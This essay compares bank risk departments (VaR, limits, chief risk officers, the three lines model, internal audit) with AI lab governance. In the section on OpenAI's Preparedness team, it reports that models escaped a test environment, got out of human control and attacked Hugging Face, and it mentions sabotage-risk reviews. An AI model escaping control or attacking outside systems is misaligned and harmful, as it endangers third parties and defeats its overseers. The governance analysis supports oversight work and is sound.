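# Risk departments in AI labs: what can be borrowed from financial risk management

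## What a financial risk department does, and why AI labs are told to copy it

Banks and trading firms have a risk department that measures the risks other staff take, sets limits on those risks and can force staff to reduce them. Its own staff do not trade or lend. In recent years several researchers have proposed that AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, set up a similar department for the dangers their models create.

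Suppose a trader holds $200 million of corporate bonds and wants to hold $300 million. The trader expects prices to rise and will earn a bonus if they do. A risk manager elsewhere in the firm, whose bonus does not depend on the trader's profits, calculates the value at risk (VaR) of the larger position. VaR is the loss that a position should not exceed over a stated period, with a stated probability. The present holding has a one-day VaR of $4 million at 99 per cent, so the trader should lose no more than $4 million on 99 days in 100. The larger position would have a VaR of $6 million, which is above the trader's limit of $5 million. The trader can buy another $50 million of bonds but needs the consent of someone more senior to buy more than that. VaR does not measure how large the loss might be on the hundredth day, so risk managers also use expected shortfall (ES), which is the average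 loss in, say, the worst 1 per cent of cases.

A limit is a measurable bound that obliges someone to act when a trader crosses it, though not necessarily by selling. *Goldman breached VAR limit 16 times in H1*, a report on the trade site Risk.net, says that sharp market swings pushed Goldman Sachs over its own VaR limit 16 times in six months, and that the bank temporarily raised the firm-wide limit in the second quarter. In the same half-year, Goldman had 40 days with trading profits above $100 million. A sceptic could conclude that banks loosen limits when trading is profitable. But violent markets raise measured risk even when nobody has bought anything, so the limit may have done its job by making somebody decide how to respond. Which reading is right depends on who raised the limit and whether that person was free to refuse.

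An escalation path is the fixed route by which a warning or a breach reaches someone with authority to act. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, lists an early warning or trigger system for breaches among the risk department's main tasks in *Principle 6* (2015) of its guidance to banks. According to the glossary in the Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Risk Governance* (2013), the path should end with the board of directors or its risk committee learning of the breach and management proposing how to bring the risk back down.

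Limits are based on the firm's risk tolerance, which is how much of a given risk the board has decided to accept. (The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, calls the firm-wide version "risk appetite".) The board should set this tolerance below the most risk the firm could bear without breaking its regulators' rules, to leave a buffer. The firm then divides it into limits for each kind of risk, business unit and product.

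The risk department is also called the central risk function. The executive who heads it is the chief risk officer (CRO), who usually has direct access to the board. A risk owner is the named person answerable for managing one particular risk. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that the CRO should not be a risk owner, because the person who advises on a decision and challenges it should not also make it. A separate internal audit team checks whether the whole arrangement works. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023) describes this team as independent of senior management and reporting directly to the board. Banks divide the work between those who take risks, those who oversee them and those who audit both, and call this the three lines model.

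### Banks gave the department power after 2008

Much of this was in written guidance well before the financial crisis. In its *Trading and Capital-Markets Activities Manual* (1998), the Federal Reserve told boards to re-evaluate their risk tolerance regularly, and made senior managers responsible for measuring risk and setting properly structured limits on it. Many firms lacked a person senior enough to enforce those limits. In *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* (2007), American Banker reviewed that year's annual filings by Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Bear Stearns, and found no chief risk officer at executive level in any of them. Lehman then announced that its finance chief would become global head of risk management and report directly to the chief executive. Lehman collapsed in September 2008, so appointing a head of risk who reported to the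 chief executive was evidently not enough.

Large commercial banks had adopted the role earlier, though often in a narrow form. In American Banker's *How crisis transformed the bank chief risk officer*, one early chief risk officer recalled that the job dealt mostly with operational risk (failures of systems, staff and procedures) because the executives in charge of credit and the balance sheet reported elsewhere.

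In the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), supervisors from five countries examined why some of eleven large banks and securities firms had fared better than others up to the end of 2007. At some of the firms with larger unexpected losses, senior managers had pushed for growth without saying how much risk they would tolerate, and balance-sheet limits "may have been freely exceeded". The supervisors stressed the authority of risk managers and their day-to-day contact with the heads of the businesses, and found less of this contact at the firms that got into trouble. They did not find that the risk departments lacked independence. Their study ended before the worst of the crisis, and the Financial Stability Board later concluded more harshly that risk departments had lacked authority, stature and independence.

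*Reporting for duty*, another Risk.net article, recounts that CROs at the major US firms had traditionally reported to the chief operating officer, the finance chief or the president. Several banks then moved the CRO higher to give the role more credibility. By 2013 the Financial Stability Board could list separate risk committees, business units that answered for the risks they created, and group-wide CROs who reported to the chief executive and had a direct link to the board's risk committee. But supervisors judged that nearly half of the surveyed firms still fell short of at least one criterion for the risk management function.

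Regulators put much of the new pattern in writing. A 2014 US rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), requires bank holding companies with $100 billion or more in assets to appoint a CRO. The CRO oversees the setting of company-wide risk limits and reports directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive. The CRO's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) replaced weaker guidance from 2010. According to the BIS's official summary, *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023), the board or its risk committee approves the CRO's appointment and dismissal, so a chief executive cannot quietly remove a CRO who objects to a decision.

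Banks strengthened their risk departments after enormous losses in the financial crisis, whereas the proposals would have AI labs do so before suffering such losses. The Financial Stability Board found that the firms worst hit by the crisis had generally made the most progress, and suggested that they may have needed to win back the market's confidence.

### What labs have: safety frameworks

AI labs already had safety frameworks to build on. These are published policies that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. If tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, the lab must have certain protections in place before it continues. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024,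 thirteen more companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to publish their own frameworks by February 2025.

The threshold in such a framework is much like a trader's limit, in that someone measures something and crossing the threshold triggers a duty, but the basis for the threshold was less clear. Campos and colleagues, writing in early 2025, found that no lab had explicitly set a risk tolerance, and that the frameworks generally neither built on nor cited the risk management literature. They also found no quantitative or even semi-quantitative assessment of risk, and no systematic search for risks that nobody had yet listed. A trader's $5 million limit follows from a decision about how much the firm is prepared to lose. A lab can set thresholds without such a decision, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are strict or lax, and perhaps the lab's own board cannot either.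 Campos and colleagues warn that risk could rise from model to model while the safeguards become less and less adequate.

### Murray's four traits

Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote that paper, made the case for borrowing to a wider audience in *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (AI Frontiers, April 2025). Murray argues that labs have developed their practices in isolation from other industries. Some of the consequences are harmless, such as using "red-teaming" and "evaluations" for what other industries call risk assessment. A more serious one is that engineers who start from the technology, without working through a full scenario of harm, can underestimate a risk by forgetting that a malicious person has reasons to try hard, or overestimate it by forgetting how many practical obstacles stand in the way.

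Murray argues that AI risk has four traits that no other single field combines, and that for each trait some field has relevant experience. Murray does not claim that AI resembles banking.

| Trait of AI risk | Field with experience of it | What labs could take from that field |
|---|---|---|
| It changes fast | Financial risk management | A named owner for each kind of risk, and regular meetings of the owners |
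| It often involves an adversary | Cybersecurity | Separate estimates of the attacker's strength and of the defences |
| It is broad | Enterprise risk management | Two independent sets of auditors, one inside the company and one outside |
| It falls on society | Environmental risk assessment | A joint assessment of several kinds of harm and several kinds of evidence |

Murray looks to finance partly because its risks change quickly, as they do in AI. A new model every few months can make earlier risk calculations obsolete, and Murray wants to learn from people used to such conditions, on trading floors where a firm can lose millions in seconds. Nuclear power seems a less useful example here because its technology changes slowly. For guidance on handling many kinds of risk, Murray turns first to enterprise risk management, the practice of managing all of a company's risks together, from lawsuits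 to broken supply chains, but also cites finance as an example of risks that are "multi-faceted and fast-moving". A bank deals with bad loans, falling prices and sudden shortages of cash at the same time, and assigns people to each. A mining company's safety scenarios are simpler, such as a machine malfunctioning and hurting a worker.

Finance and AI are only loosely alike in speed. Prices move in seconds, but banks already know how to measure the things being priced, whereas the next AI model may change the kind of harm that is possible. Finance is also not especially quick at the level of the whole industry. INSEAD Knowledge's 2023 article *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech*, which also recommends that technology firms learn from banks, puts the fastest response time in financial regulation at 30 days and argues that a serious AI crisis would need a response within one day. Speed is therefore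 a much better reason to copy what trading firms do internally than to copy how governments supervise them.

Murray turns to environmental assessment for ways to deal with harm to society, with good reason. Most risk management was developed to protect a particular person or company. The VaR of a bank's bond position, for example, measures the bank's own possible loss and leaves out losses to anyone else. If a terrorist used an AI system to develop a biological weapon, the victims would be members of the public, and the lab might lose little money. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality. Environmental assessors routinely deal with externalities, such as the harm a factory does to people living downstream, and are used to assessing damage to health, ecosystems and the economy together. A lab that copied a bank's risk department without changing what it measures could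 end up carefully controlling its own losses while overlooking harm to the public.

### Four conditions

Murray's comparison is a source of ideas, but it doesn't settle whether a financial practice will still work in an AI lab. That depends on some conditions in finance that bankers can usually take for granted. Four of them matter most, and the crisis of 2007 and 2008 is useful evidence of their importance because in several places they stopped holding.

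The first is plentiful loss data. Markets produce prices every day, and a large lender sees loans go bad every year, so a risk manager can estimate the size of a bad day from many past days. Even in finance, the estimate fails when there is little data. Before the crisis, some banks held large amounts of a new instrument, the safest-rated slices of bundles of mortgage debt, which had little price history. The banks assumed that its price would vary as little as the prices of top-rated corporate bonds, and the Senior Supervisors Group reported that this assumption turned out to be wrong. INSEAD Knowledge warned in 2023 that AI had no past crises to learn from, and that a copy of the financial industry's "riskometers" might overlook crucial sources of risk.

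Second, failures must not all be linked. A bank that lends to a thousand unrelated borrowers can expect most of them to pay in any given year. But when one event ruins many borrowers, lenders face the same problem as engineers do when several safeguards fail for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In 2007 several firms discovered that they were more exposed overall to risky American mortgages than they had first recognised, because holdings in different parts of the business depended on the same kind of loan.

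Third, someone must be able to cut a position quickly. A limit works because a trader who exceeds it can sell. Selling requires a buyer, and the firm also needs liquidity, meaning resources it can use at once to meet sudden demands while it gets out. Some firms in the supervisors' study had spotted the trouble by mid-2006 and had up to a year to sell or hedge (take an offsetting position) while this was still practical and fairly cheap. Firms whose senior managers took up the matter only in 2007 found that it was already becoming too late.

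The last condition is that losses fall largely on the firm. A bank holds capital, its own funds, to absorb losses so that others do not bear them. Its shareholders lose money first, so they have a selfish reason to pay for a strong risk department. Even banks meet this condition only partly. The crisis began in one part of American mortgage lending and, as INSEAD Knowledge notes, later affected migration and inequality around the world.

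These conditions affect different parts of a risk department, so an AI lab needs to assess each part separately before adopting it. Measurements and limits depend most on loss data. A second safeguard adds much to the first only if the two don't tend to fail together. Escalation achieves little if nobody can cut the position in time, and capital protects outsiders only against losses that money can compensate.

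## Risk owners, a central risk function and internal audit

An AI lab could probably copy the three lines model with fewer changes than any other part of a bank's risk department, because the model needs no price history and no market to sell into. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) worked out who in an AI company would do each line's job.

The model's origin seems uncertain. Schuett mentions theories of a military, sporting or quality-control origin, and thinks the first explicit mention was probably in 2003, in a report by Britain's financial regulator or in an academic paper. The model spread after the 2008 crisis, when supervisors began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of audit chiefs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, adoption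 among financial institutions was 96 per cent. The AI labs and big technology companies did not seem to have adopted it when Schuett looked, although the technology companies had internal auditors.

### How the three lines would handle a release

Suppose a lab wants to release a new model in four weeks. Tests show that the model is much better than its predecessor at finding software flaws, which would help programmers fix them and criminals exploit them. The research team has trained the model to refuse to help with attacks and thinks this is enough.

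The research and product teams, which build the model, are the first line, and Schuett would make their managers responsible for its risks. Responsibility would rise from the lead researcher on the project, through the head of the wider research area, to a single executive such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting it between executives because that dilutes it. The lead researcher would search databases of past incidents, estimate how likely and how harmful misuse would be, and choose the protections. One option is to let customers use the model only through the lab's servers, where the lab can watch for abuse and block users.

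The risk department, the second line, helps the research team and challenges it. It supplies knowledge that researchers may lack, such as what the law requires or how best to attack a safety filter, and it drafts the policies and templates they use. It then questions the result, asking whether the testers tried as hard as a criminal would, whether a customer could remove the model's refusals with a little extra training, and why the lead researcher called the remaining risk acceptable.

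Schuett thinks that companies should arguably avoid staffing this department with safety researchers, and observes that safety research teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. Safety researchers also often build the refusals and filters that the second line has to challenge, so they would be checking their own work.

A risk department that still objects after three weeks has less power in Schuett's version than it would in a bank. A bank's risk manager can hold a trader to a limit. Schuett's second line monitors and challenges, and a legal team with the power to decide would count as part of the first line. The chief risk officer can take the disagreement to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. A lab could therefore adopt all three lines and still give nobody below the chief executive the power to stop the release, except people in the research and product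 teams.

Internal audit, the third line, would usually come in later and examine how the lab reached its decision. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) lists several things auditors could examine. They could ask how the lab chose which abilities to test, since it won't find dangers it doesn't test for. They could check whether test results predict how the model behaves in the real world. They could also sit in when staff discuss the results, because researchers who want to release a model may unconsciously play down a worrying score.

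Auditors would also check whether the lab had followed its own safety framework. A pause would cost the lab a great deal, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether people are merely ticking boxes. The auditors would examine the risk department and the three lines arrangement in the same way.

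The board would then receive a report from the chief risk officer on how much risk the lab is running and another from the head of internal audit on how far to trust the first. In Schuett's example, the head of internal audit might report that the method for evaluating risks is flawed. Outside directors need this check because they work part-time and otherwise learn about the company mainly from the executives they oversee. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, they reportedly believed he had withheld important information from them. Schuett doubts that anyone can say what an internal audit team would have changed, but the case shows how much can depend on what a board knows.

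An engineer who thought the release was dangerous but feared being fired for saying so could also go to the auditors, who do not report to the engineer's managers. Telling them would keep secret technical details inside the company.

### Where the arrangement is weak

In a bank, the second line can recalculate a trader's value at risk from market prices, which the trader does not control. A lab's risk department has no such outside source and depends largely on tests that the research team designed and ran. Schuett, citing Zhivitskaya's work on the three lines in finance, warns that the second line may not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. A lab could reduce this problem by giving the risk department its own access to the model, its own testers and enough computing power to run its own tests. Without these, the department could do little more than ask questions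 about the results the research team presents.

A more familiar complaint is that internal audit slows a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett finds it plausible that internal auditors would still have found flaws in some of the assessment methods and reported them to the board, and that fixing them might have delayed the release by weeks or months. Schuett argues that such a delay can be in the company's own interest, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example only partly supports the argument, because Bard's mistakes embarrassed Google and its shareholders lost money, whereas a lab might lose very little if its model helped a criminal and nobody could trace the crime back to the model.

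Senior managers can also influence the internal auditors informally, even though the audit team formally answers to the board. Research on other industries describes auditors who team up with the managers they should be watching. Schuett suggests adding outsiders, such as external auditors and independent testers, who have less to lose by displeasing the chief executive. But outsiders often lack context, and a company may not want to show them its unreleased research, so Schuett recommends using both insiders and outsiders.

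Another problem is that few people know both AI and auditing, and an auditor who cannot tell a good test of a model from a bad one will approve either. Labs can teach AI to auditors or auditing to AI specialists, and Schuett suggests doing some of each. Arndorfer and Minto's 2015 critique, which Schuett summarises, found a similar problem in banks, where second-line staff often lacked the skill to challenge the first line and were too close to the people making the profits.

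Critics also worry that three layers of checking give everyone a false sense of security. Schuett quotes the remark that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A researcher may take a chance because they expect the risk department to catch any mistake, while the risk department assumes that the researchers understand their own model.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk, so its practical effect is hard to judge. There is some evidence for internal audit by itself. A survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit, but an audit could reassure a manager without making the unit safer. Past scandals at companies that used the model are weak evidence against it, since those companies may have used it badly.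 The model's popularity is some evidence in its favour, but also weak, because companies may simply have copied one another. As Schuett concedes, the case for using the model in an AI lab therefore rests mostly on plausibility.

### A committee of risk owners

Schuett makes each manager responsible for the risks of what they build. Malcolm Murray's scheme, borrowed from finance, would instead assign each type of risk to a named owner. Murray suggests that AI companies appoint owners for areas such as malware, discrimination, national security and unemployment, which was not standard practice in April 2025. Murray argues in AI Frontiers that a committee of these owners can act quickly because it deals only with risk, and can see where two owners should work together because it covers every kind of risk.

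Under Schuett's scheme, the lead researcher owns all of the new model's risks, including hacking and biological risk. Under Murray's, someone owns hacking risk across all the lab's models. That person is better placed to notice that three models, each acceptable alone, together give criminals a complete set of tools, but the lead researcher is better placed to change the new model before its release.

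A lab could use both, but it would need to write down who decides. Schuett warns that gaps appear when two teams each assume that the other is dealing with a risk, and a lab with two sets of owners would be prone to this mistake. Murray's committee also doesn't replace a second line. If the owner of hacking risk wants the model released on time, four colleagues who want the same thing will not challenge them much.

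### Nearly the same roles in the European Code

The European Union has written a version of the three lines into its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers can use the Code to show that they meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may instead use other suitable methods, and the European Commission's enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

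Commitment 8 of the Code covers responsibility for "systemic risks", broadly the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. In the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the roles closely match those in the "three lines" model, though the commitment never uses that phrase.

| Part of the three lines model | Name in Commitment 8 | Who should hold the role |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
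| First line | Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and the managers below them |
| Second line | Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Third line | Assurance | A suitable person or committee, such as a chief audit executive, supported by an internal audit function or an equivalent |

The strictest wording applies to the second line. The executive who supports and monitors risk management "must not also be responsible" for business activities that may create the risk, such as research or product development, so a head of research could not hold this job too. The company must also give everyone with a role in risk management the resources they need, and under Commitment 8 these include staff, money, computing power and access to information. Computing power and access to information would partly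 solve the problem of a risk department that sees only what researchers show it.

Other parts are looser. A company is presumed to comply if it follows the detailed arrangement "as appropriate" for its risks, so a different arrangement might also satisfy the Code. The phrase "or equivalent" allows for a company with no internal audit team, and smaller companies can give the oversight role to a single director. The second-line executive's tasks also include conducting risk assessments, which Schuett leaves mainly to the first line. An executive who both conducts and monitors the assessments has some of the same conflict of interest as a researcher who does both, which makes the audit role more important.

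Commitment 8 is also weaker than the rules for banks, because it does not require the board to approve the second-line executive's dismissal or give that executive a direct line to the board's risk committee. It does list signs of a healthy risk culture, including incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel able to raise concerns.

### Choices in setting up internal audit

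A lab that wanted to fill the third-line role would have to decide what its auditors examine, who employs them, how often they audit and what they may see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) works through these four choices with Commitment 8 in mind.

Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it or the people who govern it. For the release described above, a model-level audit would check whether the hacking tests were sound and whether a determined attacker could get past the model's refusals. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is also the most expensive kind of audit and can delay a release. Its findings go out of date the fastest, since attackers keep finding new ways round refusals. A system-level audit would check whether the lab's monitoring would detect a customer using the model for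 an attack, and whether staff could then cut the customer off. Ordinary computer-security auditors can do much of this work, but they would learn only whether the lab catches abuse, not how often the model complies with it.

In a governance-level audit, auditors would check whether the executive who approved the release had seen the worst results and had the authority to refuse. They can do this cheaply with interviews and documents. Gomez and colleagues use Equifax, the American credit-rating company, to show how such an audit can mislead. Equifax had written risk registers and incident procedures, which might have satisfied an auditor who read nothing else, but in 2017 attackers got in through known software flaws that the company had not patched.

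Gomez and colleagues consider combining all three levels the most robust and most expensive option. A lab with a small audit team should probably begin with systems and governance. Outside organisations already test the leading labs' models for dangerous abilities, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone provides similar assurance about the labs' governance.

A lab can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or keep a head of audit and bring in specialists as needed. Its own auditors learn how the company works and can handle secrets inside its security systems, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and brings an established method, but it knows less about the technology and may also be selling the lab consulting services. It would have to take sensitive material outside the lab or do without it. Gomez and colleagues prefer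 the mixed arrangement for its flexibility, because the head of audit can keep the most dangerous material inside and still bring in an expert on cyberattacks, for example. Someone must then decide who owns each finding and who makes sure that the lab fixes the problem. A lab can also change its arrangement later. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

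AI differs most from banking in how often audits are needed. Auditors normally review high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would examine one release and miss about two before the next audit. Quarterly audits would keep up better, but a formal audit can take several weeks, and the auditors' questions often have to be answered by the safety staff who should be testing the next model. Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the riskiest areas or the period after a serious incident.

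An unscheduled "rapid assurance" review is quicker, at six to eight weeks. That is still between a third and a little over half of the time between releases, so in many cases the review would come too late for the current release and would inform the next one instead. Only continuous auditing, in which software automatically checks records such as access logs, is fast enough to keep up with the labs. It is expensive to build, needs a great deal of sensitive data, and raises the question of who audits the auditing software. It also works much better for checking some things, such as who opened a file, than others, such as whether a chief executive gave a warning proper attention.

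The hardest choice is what to let auditors see, because a thorough audit can itself create a security risk. Auditors are supposed to see everything they need, which in a lab may include the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anyone who stole a copy of the weights would have the model. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information. Organisation charts and policies are fairly harmless to share, but they show only what the lab intends. Detailed procedures show how the safeguards work, and could help an attacker get round them. Interviews and incident records show whether staff follow the procedures. Technical material, such as weights, logs and test results, gives the strongest evidence but is the riskiest to share.

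Some outside reviewers have managed with restricted access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain an openly released model to be dangerous, and made recommendations from the written method alone. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it used written answers, interviews and a checklist, and rated the strength of the evidence on each point. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had access to the private reasoning of two OpenAI models for a limited time and at a limited rate. Internal auditors could use similar arrangements, including secure rooms and recorded sessions. If a lab still refuses to show them something important, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to say openly that they can offer only limited assurance. A board should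 take that statement seriously, because it would mean that nobody independent had checked something important.

### What the labs have written down

The labs' published frameworks contain few of these roles. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn from a risk management framework that Campos, Papadatos and colleagues had proposed earlier that year. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A criterion scored 0 per cent if the company's framework did not mention it, 25 if the framework partly addressed it and 100 if the treatment was exemplary. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

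Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 per cent, and Cohere had the lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. On governance alone, Anthropic scored 49 per cent, OpenAI 35, xAI 16, Meta 15 and Google DeepMind 12. Scores were lowest for roles that a bank would consider basic.

| Role | Companies scoring 0%, out of 12 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 8 | Anthropic, 75% |
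| Central risk function | 9 | NVIDIA, 50% |
| Risk committee of managers | 9 | G42, 90% |
| Internal audit of AI risk | 7 | Microsoft, 50% |

The median for each of these roles was therefore zero. By contrast, ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for having a procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model. Most of them had written down how to make the decision but not who would independently check it.

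Anthropic's 75 per cent was for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant decisions to train or release models, oversees the company's safety policy and can receive anonymous reports of breaches. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the post belongs to the first line or the second. An approval can be a check on somebody else's proposal, as when a bank's risk manager refuses a trader a larger position, or it can be the decision itself. At Anthropic, the reports on a model's abilities and safeguards went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who shared their decisions with the board. That looks more like making the decision than challenging it. If so, Anthropic still needed somebody to challenge the officer's decisions.

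These scores are based on companies' written frameworks, so they would be too low for a company with good practices but a short framework, and too high for one that made good promises and broke them. The criteria came from a template that several of the same researchers had written, so a lab that preferred a different structure would also lose marks. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework. But these problems probably don't explain a median of zero, because a company with a chief risk officer for AI would have little reason to leave this out of its risk policy.

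The study's age is a bigger problem. It assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced with version 3 in February 2026. OpenAI also added its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the requirements of a Californian law and the European Code. The Head of Preparedness, Head of Safety Systems, Chief Information Security Officer, Chief Compliance Officer and General Counsel may propose changes to this framework, as may the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that advises on releases. The legal department manages updates, and the company promises to assess the whole document at least once a year. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for European purposes.

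OpenAI's published text names no chief risk officer and no internal audit function. OpenAI promises continuing "legal and compliance reviews" of whether its risk management follows the framework, and it has outside audits of its computer security. Compliance reviewers can establish that staff ran the required tests, but they may not be able to judge the tests' quality. The published text is a summary of a longer document for the European authorities, so OpenAI may have assigned more of the Commitment 8 roles than outsiders can see.

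Stelling and colleagues suggest why governance is a promising place for labs to improve. If one company adopted the best provision that any of the twelve companies had written on each point, it would score 75 per cent for governance but only 39 per cent for risk analysis. They think the gap may mean that better risk analysis requires methods nobody has invented, while companies could improve governance mostly by adopting what already exists. This fits with the fact that governance reforms don't require loss data, although companies with less advanced models may also find it easier to write ambitious promises that they seldom have to keep.

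### One central team or experts in each team

OpenAI's Preparedness team was close to a central risk team for catastrophic dangers. It assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to TNW's summary of that report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. OpenAI denied having disbanded the team. It told TNW that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both accounts describe the work as divided by subject, but they differ over whether the Preparedness team still exists.

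The timing attracted attention. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Then in early August, OpenAI slowed its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a level the company called critical. TNW notes that this sequence does not prove a connection, and that OpenAI has not said who made the August decision.

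One reason to have a central team is that some incidents involve more than one category of risk. In the attack on Hugging Face, models that had got out of human control carried out skilled hacking. An owner of cyber risk would watch for the hacking, but OpenAI's own framework treats loss of control as a different category. A lab that divides its experts by subject has to make sure that somebody is looking at both. A central team can also be held to account, because regulators and staff know whom to ask afterwards if a named team is responsible for declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. Its members also have some distance from the people whose job is to get the product out.

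There is also a reasonable case against relying on a central team. TNW describes how such a team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on, because it writes its assessments far from the engineers who could fix the problem. Many security departments have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason. Risk managers at the banks that got into trouble in 2007 had been similarly distant from the businesses. At OpenAI, something still slowed the model in August under the new arrangement.

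Separating the first and second lines resolves much of this disagreement. Biologists and hackers who sit with the engineers make the first line better at its job. They are close to Murray's risk owners, and if they meet under one head of safety, they may work as Murray's committee does. But they cannot also be the independent second line for work they helped to do. A lab that has the resources should have both experts in the teams and a smaller central group that reports to somebody else. The main difficulty is staffing, since there are few specialists in biological weapons or cyberattacks and a lab would need some of them to check the others.

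Whether OpenAI still has a second line therefore depends more on whom Jain reports to than on the team's name. TNW reports that OpenAI moved safety back into its research organisation in July. If the head of safety reports to the head of research, the European Code's test would require a different executive, with no responsibility for research or products, to hold the support and monitoring role. OpenAI has not publicly named such an executive.

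The reorganisation also casts doubt on an assumption behind annual governance audits, that a company's decision-making structure changes slowly. The framework OpenAI published in May lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes. By August, Dylan Scandinaro, who had held that job since February, had moved to work on self-improving AI systems. According to TNW, Preparedness is the third safety team OpenAI has broken up, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. An auditor who mapped OpenAI's safety responsibilities in the spring would have had to start again in the autumn, so a lab that reorganises this often should have a governance audit after each reorganisation as well as once a year.

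## Measuring risk and setting limits

A risk manager can hold a trader to a limit only after the bank has decided what to measure and how much of it to allow. The decision starts with the board. Suppose the directors accept a one-day 99 per cent VaR of $100 million for all the bank's trading. The risk department divides it among the trading businesses, perhaps $60 million for bonds, $50 million for shares and $40 million for currencies. The limits can add up to more than $100 million because the businesses seldom have their worst days together. The head of bond trading then divides the $60 million among desks, and the head of one desk allows a trader $5 million.

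Banks add other limits because a trader can take a large risk without raising VaR much. One caps how much a desk may hold in any single company's bonds. Another caps what the desk would lose if interest rates rose by a hundredth of a percentage point.

### What VaR misses

Strictly, VaR at 97.5 per cent is the smallest amount that the loss will stay within at least 97.5 per cent of the time. Suppose a position loses nothing with a probability of 97 per cent, $10 million with a probability of 2 per cent and $500 million with a probability of 1 per cent. The chance of losing nothing falls just short of 97.5 per cent, but the chance of losing $10 million or less is 99 per cent, so VaR is $10 million. ES averages the worst 2.5 per cent of cases, which consist of the $500 million loss (1 per cent) and part of the $10 million loss (1.5 per cent):

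ES = (1% × $500 million + 1.5% × $10 million) ÷ 2.5% = $206 million

If the worst loss were $50 million, VaR would still be $10 million, but ES would fall to $26 million. A trader with only a VaR limit could therefore swap a possible loss of $50 million for one of $500 million without using more of the limit. Partly for this reason, the Basel Committee has replaced VaR with ES in its capital rules for trading.

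VaR would be even less useful to an AI lab. Suppose a lab's models do no serious harm in 99 years out of 100 and cause a catastrophe in the other. The yearly VaR at 97.5 per cent is zero, however many people the catastrophe would kill. ES would reflect the catastrophe, but the lab could calculate it only if it knew how severe and how likely the worst case was. Even a small error in that probability can change ES greatly. In the bank's example, if the probability of the $500 million loss were estimated at 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and that of the $10 million loss at 2.5 per cent, VaR would not change, but ES would fall by almost half, from $206 million to $108 million.

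### Three thousand quiet years

Risk managers backtest a VaR model by comparing its forecasts with what then happened. Losses should exceed a one-day 99 per cent VaR on one day in 100, or about 2.5 days in a year of 250 trading days. (In Goldman Sachs's 16 breaches, VaR exceeded the bank's limit, rather than losses exceeding VaR.) Under the Basel Committee's 1996 scheme, supervisors accept up to four days a year on which losses exceed VaR, look more closely at five to nine, and presume the model is faulty at ten or more. A sound model has about an 11 per cent chance of five or more such days in a year, but well under one chance in a thousand of ten or more, so one year is enough to expose a very bad model.

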